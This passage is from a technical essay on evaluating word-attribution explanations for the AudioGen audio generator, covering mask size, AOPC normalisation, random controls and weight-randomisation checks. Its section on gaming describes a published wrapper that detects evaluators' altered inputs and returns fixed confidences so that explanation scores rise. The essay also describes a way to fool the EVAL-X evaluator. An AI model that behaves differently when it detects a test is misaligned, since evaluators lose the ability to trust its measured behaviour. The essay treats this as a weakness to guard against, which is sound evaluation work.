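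The ceiling also applies only to deleting sentences. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words, the typical agreement fell to 0.168. Deleting a word usually changes the log-odds less than deleting a sentence, so noise probably makes up a larger share of each attribution. Word-level attributions would therefore need their own ceiling.

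## Controls for size, chance and gaming

A score can mislead even when it is well above the variation between random seeds. Marking many words improves the scores on both the factual and counterfactual tests, random words sometimes do as well as the marked ones, and a developer can tune an explanation, or even the model, to the test. An evaluator can check for these problems by adding a few rows to the results table.

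### How size changes a score

Kang and colleagues measure the size of a mask by its average value, so a mask that keeps the whole prompt has a size of 1. They varied the strength of the size penalty used to train AudioGenX and tested the effect on 100 captions. Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.001 improved the keep-test fidelity from 0.398 to 0.138, close to the floor of 0.128 that they measured on their test captions. They report that the size also rose from 0.07 to 0.51, but they later give a size of 0.426 for the setting that scored 0.138, and 0.517 only after they weakened a second penalty too. By either figure, the mask became at least six times larger as the method's score went from poor to nearly perfect.

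In the AudioGenX paper's results table, AudioGenX's masks have an average size of 0.455, larger than those of Grad-CAM-a (0.406), Grad-CAM-e (0.422) and the method by Chefer and colleagues (0.441). Only AtMan (0.497) and the random mask (0.500) are larger. This contradicts the paper's claim that AudioGenX achieved the best scores "while also maintaining the smallest size".

Size probably doesn't explain AudioGenX's lead, though. The version trained only on the factual loss has a mask size of 0.360, smaller than any rival's, yet its keep-test fidelity of 0.145 is still better than the best rival's 0.195. Size matters more for the claim that the two losses complement each other. The full method beats both single-loss versions, but its masks are 18% to 26% larger. To separate the effect of mask size from that of combining the losses, the researchers could have adjusted the penalty until all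 three versions had masks of the same size.

The sizes of the competing methods' soft masks also depend on an arbitrary choice of scaling. For most of these methods, Kang and colleagues divided each value by the largest value in the prompt. Squaring the results would make every mask smaller without changing the ranking of the words.

### Equal sizes, and averages over sizes

The simplest remedy is to take the same number of words from each attribution, as Chang and colleagues do. But the result can depend on how many words are taken. A method that ranks the best word first but the next few poorly will do well with one word and badly with four.

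Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, therefore average each score over four sizes: 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. In a six-word prompt, the two smallest sizes amount to less than one word, so it makes more sense to use every size from one word to six. This gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), where s is again the probability of the original output:

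AOPC = (1/N) × sum over i from 1 to N of [s(x) − s(x without the top i words)]

Removing the highest-ranked words first gives a version of comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-ranked words first gives a version of sufficiency.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the AOPC depends on the model as well as the attribution. They take two models that each add up four inputs, with the weights below, and give each model an attribution that matches its weights exactly:

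| Model | Weights | Drops as the top inputs go | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Both attributions are perfect, but the second scores better on both tests because its model relies mostly on one input.

Interactions between inputs also change the highest comprehensiveness any attribution can reach. In one example, this maximum is 0.6 when the model needs only one input from each of two pairs (like "cheerful, happy") and 0.925 when it needs both inputs from each pair (like "hot dog").

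Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the highest and lowest AOPC that any ordering of the words can produce for a given model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both perfect attributions above then score 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency. The correction can be large for real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one classifier and around 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared uncorrected scores across models.

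Normalising changed the rankings of attribution methods on one model much less than it changed the rankings of models. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.81 and 0.99 for the rankings of methods before and after normalisation, but as low as 0.25 for the rankings of models. An evaluator who compares several methods on AudioGen can therefore usually skip normalisation, but an evaluator who wants to know whether AudioGen is easier to explain than another generator needs it.

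Finding the highest and lowest scores that any ordering can reach takes a lot of computation. A prompt of 12 words has 479 million orderings, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. Even so, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on BERT, a small model by current standards. Short prompts are easier because different orderings share subsets of words, and "a dog barks while rain falls" has only 64 subsets. But if the evaluator regenerates clips, every score is noisy, and a search for the highest and lowest values will tend to select chance extremes and exaggerate the range.

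### Full and empty inputs as reference points

A cheaper correction needs just one extra measurement, the model's score on an empty input. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, call the gap between the full and empty inputs the null difference, D. With sufficiency and comprehensiveness written as drops in probability, their normalised scores are:

share preserved by the keep test = 1 − sufficiency / D

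share lost in the remove test = comprehensiveness / D

They limit both shares to between 0 and 1.

Normalisation exposes scores that come from the model's default answer. One dataset contains Wikipedia comments that people labelled for personal attacks, and the classifier answers "no attack" when it receives no text. A marked set for a harmless comment can therefore pass the keep test even if it is empty. On a scale where 1 is best, the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." scored 0.971 with nothing marked. After normalisation, the marked sets for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty set.

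Dividing by D works badly when D is small. If the output has a probability of 0.99 with the full input and 0.97 with the empty one, D is 0.02, so a drop of 0.01 counts as half of the possible effect, although it could easily be noise. Reporting D beside the shares lets readers spot these cases.

Kang and colleagues give no score for an empty mask, but the smallest masks in their sweep are nearly empty. At a mask size of 0.07, the keep-test fidelity was 0.398, almost the same as AudioGenX's remove-test fidelity of 0.405. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different captions, but it suggests that removing the words AudioGenX marks changes the top label about as much as suppressing nearly the whole prompt, and that the remove score may have little room to improve.

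### Detecting padding in a marked set

Normalisation still doesn't penalise a marked set for containing useless words. Carton and colleagues test for these by deleting random words from the marked set, first 5% of them, then 10% and so on, and plotting how quickly each normalised score gets worse. They call the plots fidelity curves. Applied to the earlier examples, the expected patterns are:

| Marked set | Keep-test score worsens | Remove-test score worsens |
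| --- | --- | --- |
| Each word matters on its own | fast | fast |
| The words can replace each other ("cheerful, happy") | slowly | fast |
| The words need each other ("hot dog") | fast | slowly |
| Many of the words are useless | slowly | slowly |

They applied this to passages that human annotators had marked. In film reviews, the marked words mostly repeated each other, so removing some of them hardly changed the result of the keep test. In MultiRC, where each question needs several sentences, the marked sentences depended on each other. The method suits long marked sets, since a set of two words gives only one intermediate point.

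### Random masks

A random control measures how well an attribution would score if it contained no information about the model. It can also reveal mistakes in the evaluation. For example, the random mask in the AudioGenX evaluation should score the same on the factual and counterfactual tests if its values are uniformly distributed, and its scores matched to within about the ± margin reported for each.

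A much larger difference between these scores would have suggested an error in one of the tests, such as a different temperature or a KL computed in the wrong direction. This check cannot detect an error common to both tests. It also needs adjusting for marked sets that keep or remove whole words. Removing two random words from a six-word prompt leaves four, so the remove test on two random words should match the keep test on four.

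Shuffling an AudioGenX explanation's own values among the words gives a closer control than the uniform mask. The uniform mask averages 0.5 rather than 0.455, and its values are spread evenly, whereas AudioGenX pushes values towards 0 or 1. If the attribution gives "dog" 0.9, "barks" 0.8 and every other word 0.1, the shuffled version might give 0.9 to "while" and 0.8 to "a". Shuffling keeps the size and mix of values the same, so any difference in score comes from which words received the high values.

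Well-known attribution methods can do little or no better than choosing tokens at random. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's rewriting test on film-review sentences measured the average share of tokens masked, where less is better. With the fine-tuned Gemma-2b and the smallest editor, the share was 44.6% for random choice, 44.1% for KernelSHAP and 45.7% for integrated gradients, a popular method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Without the random baseline, a reader could have taken KernelSHAP's 44.1% as a respectable result. Gradient norm, a much simpler method, needed only 33.5%.

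### Training an explanation on its own test

AudioGenX is trained with two losses that optimize for nearly the same things the keep and remove tests measure, which gives it an advantage over methods not designed for these tests.

Optimising for a score doesn't make the score false. If removing the marked words makes the barking disappear, then the barking depended on them, however the method found them. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) argue that optimising a measure within the rules shouldn't count as "mere gaming", because benchmarks are meant to inspire such efforts. For a user who wants to know which words to delete, searching for the deletion with the largest effect is reasonable.

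The advantage weakens the comparison with other methods. Grad-CAM's low scores show that its values are a poor guide to which words to keep or delete in AudioGen, but they don't show that it would fail at other tasks. AudioGenX's high scores are weak evidence that it is faithful in ways the two tests don't measure.

Zhou and Shah (2022) prove in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that sufficiency and comprehensiveness, averaged over sizes, depend only on the order in which an attribution ranks the words, and that each score is a sum over the steps in that order. A beam search can therefore look for the best-scoring order directly, without any attribution method. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the method that scores best does more than approximate the result of that search.

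Training on the score can't fully explain AudioGenX's results. Its evaluation regenerates the clips, and the versions trained with a single loss also did well on the test they weren't trained for. The version trained only to keep the output intact had a remove-test fidelity of 0.360, against 0.235 for the best rival. The version trained only to change the output had a keep-test fidelity, where lower is better, of 0.143, against 0.195 for the best rival. The two tests are related, so this evidence is not fully independent.

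Optimisation can also find results that pass the test but aren't what the user wants. AudioGenX's counterfactual loss rewards any change in the decoder's vector. If the prompt asks for dog barks and rain, a mask that turns the clip into noise can score as well as one that removes only the barking. Checking that the rain is still audible after removing "dog barks" would catch this.

### Gaming the test through the model

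Hsia and colleagues show that someone who controls the model can raise its scores without changing its explanations at all. They exploit the fact that a text with missing words looks different from a complete one. Their wrapper around a text classifier works in three steps:

1. They train a second classifier, the case detector, to recognise whether an input is a complete text, the marked words alone, or a text without its marked words. For the last two, it also learns which label the original text received.
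2. If the text is complete, the wrapper passes it to the original model and returns the usual answer.
3. If the input contains only marked words, the wrapper returns the original label with a confidence of 1. If the marked words are missing, it returns that label with a confidence of 0.

Users always submit complete texts, so they see the same predictions and explanations as before. The evaluator's altered texts trigger the wrapper. These are the results for a set of film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the marked set:

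| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, with the wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 score was 92.4 in every case. Randomly chosen tokens with the wrapper scored better than LIME without it. Sufficiency improved much less, by 0.05 on average, because the original model was already 85.8% confident on the marked words alone.

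Hsia and colleagues conclude that these measures are not suitable as benchmarks. That seems right for a public leaderboard where contestants supply both the model and the explanations. Gaming is less of a worry for a developer who tests attribution methods on an unmodified model. The risk for an auditor is somewhere in between, because a vendor who expects an audit could build in such a detector. Testing with several kinds of replacement would make this harder, since a detector trained on deleted words may not recognise fluent rewrites. However, the vendor could train it on those too.

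Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, which runs the keep test on a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts instead of the original model. EVAL-X is meant to catch explanations that encode the answer, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". They took the model's predicted label and marked the ten words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. From these words, the evaluator labelled 83.7% of the reviews correctly, close enough to the original model's 92.5% on the full text for the explanations to escape detection. The choice of words depended only on the predicted label and word counts, so it did not show how the model reached its answer.

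The audio evaluation may have a similar weakness, because PaSST is also a separate evaluator. A rule that marks every word naming a sound would select "dog", "barks" and "rain" without running AudioGen. Many of AudioGenX's highest values go to such words ("thunder", "laughter", "footsteps"), and its lowest to words like "before" and "then". Kang and colleagues didn't test such a rule, which would be a harder baseline to beat than a random mask. If it scored as well as AudioGenX, the computationally intensive part of the method would add little on most prompts.

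### Randomising the model's weights

An attribution should depend on the model it explains. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test of this for saliency maps, which are heat maps showing the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or one layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the originals. If the maps barely change, the method can't be showing what the model learned.

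According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of gradient methods, Adebayo and colleagues found that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because they were independent of the model's weights and of its training data. The check for training data compares the original model with one trained on shuffled labels.

Kang and colleagues applied the weight test to one prompt, about a person typing and clicking a mouse. After they randomised AudioGen's decoder, AudioGenX gave all the words similar values, from 0.20 to 0.27. Their conclusion that its explanations are "reliable and trustworthy" is too strong, because the rivals' values were also fairly flat, for example 0.49 to 0.57 for AtMan and 0.67 to 0.75 for Grad-CAM-e, and those methods did no better than chance on the keep test. Passing the weight test rules out one kind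 of failure, and one prompt is a small sample even for that. A fuller version would use many prompts and correlate the values from the trained and randomised models.

Failing the check isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. The researchers built images containing two objects and trained one model to recognise the first and another to recognise the second, so they knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) shows that the outcome also depends on how the evaluator randomises the weights.

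### Testing the measures themselves

Tomsett and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods by their scores, and measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value for any version of the measures was 0.48. The method with the best average score can therefore easily score worse than another method on a given image.

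Agreement may be low because the measure is noisy or because different methods are best for different images. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats reliability as necessary for validity, meaning that a measure with inconsistent results can't be measuring what it should. That follows only if the true ranking of methods is the same for every image, which nobody has established. Either way, an average over 1,000 prompts is poor evidence about which method to trust for one prompt. Evaluators could report how often each method beats the others on individual prompts without generating new clips.

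Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define a measure's diagnosticity as how often it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Since nobody knows which explanation is more faithful, they treat a random one as unfaithful and one from an attribution method as faithful. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness had higher diagnosticity than the other measures.

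This is encouraging, but diagnosticity assumes that the explanations being tested are more faithful than random ones, which can be false. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiment, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients hardly differed from random choice, and a measure that correctly showed no difference would get a lower diagnosticity score. Telling a good explanation from a random one is also easier than ranking two good ones. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in words and edits the models themselves, so it relies less on random explanations as stand-ins for unfaithful ones.

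### A sample report

Suppose an attribution marks "dog barks" in the prompt "a dog barks while rain falls", and the original clip has barking over rain. The classifier labels that clip "dog" with a probability of 0.80, its highest for any label. The evaluator generates 100 clips with new seeds for each version of the prompt and compares each with the original. As the control, the evaluator can test all 14 other pairs of words instead of drawing pairs at random.

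All the numbers in this table are invented. Brackets contain 95% intervals, except in the rows for the other pairs, where they contain the lowest and highest values among those pairs.

| Prompt | Fidelity for "dog" | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full prompt, new seeds | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.16) | 0.06 (0.05 to 0.07) | This is the seed floor |
| Empty prompt | 0.76 (0.74 to 0.78) | 0.40 (0.39 to 0.41) | Deleting words will rarely change the clip more than this |
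| Keep "dog barks" | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) | 0.11 (0.10 to 0.12) | Enough for the barking but not for the whole clip |
| Keep another pair | 0.44 (0.09 to 0.76) | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.40) | No other pair preserves the barking as well, but "dog rain" preserves the whole clip better |
| Remove "dog barks" | 0.66 (0.62 to 0.70) | 0.25 (0.23 to 0.27) | The barking needed at least one of these words |
| Remove another pair | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.18) | No other pair matters as much for the barking |
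| Replace "dog barks" with random words | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.27 (0.25 to 0.29) | The gap in the sentence explains little of the effect |

The keep test's fidelity is below the floor because "dog barks" produces a loud dog more reliably than the full prompt does. The divergence is above the floor because the rain is missing. With "dog rain", the divergence is 0.07, about the same as for a rerun, so that pair is the better two-word attribution for the whole clip.

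In the remove test, the distance from the floor to the empty prompt is 0.64. Removing "dog barks" covers 0.54, or 84% of the distance, while removing another pair covers 9% on average.

The intervals cover only the random draws for the new clips, not the classifier's errors. They apply only to this original clip, so a clip in which the rain drowned out the dog would need its own table.

The comparison with other pairs is also weaker evidence than it looks. "Dog barks" ranks first of 15 pairs in the remove test, but a pair chosen at random would rank first one time in 15, or about 7%. With this control, a six-word prompt can't give a result below the usual 5% threshold, however large the effect. If the marked pair ranked first in two prompts of this length, the probability would fall to 1 in 225. The table for one prompt already takes 3,300 clips, most of them for the other pairs, so an evaluator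 with many prompts could generate far fewer clips for each prompt.
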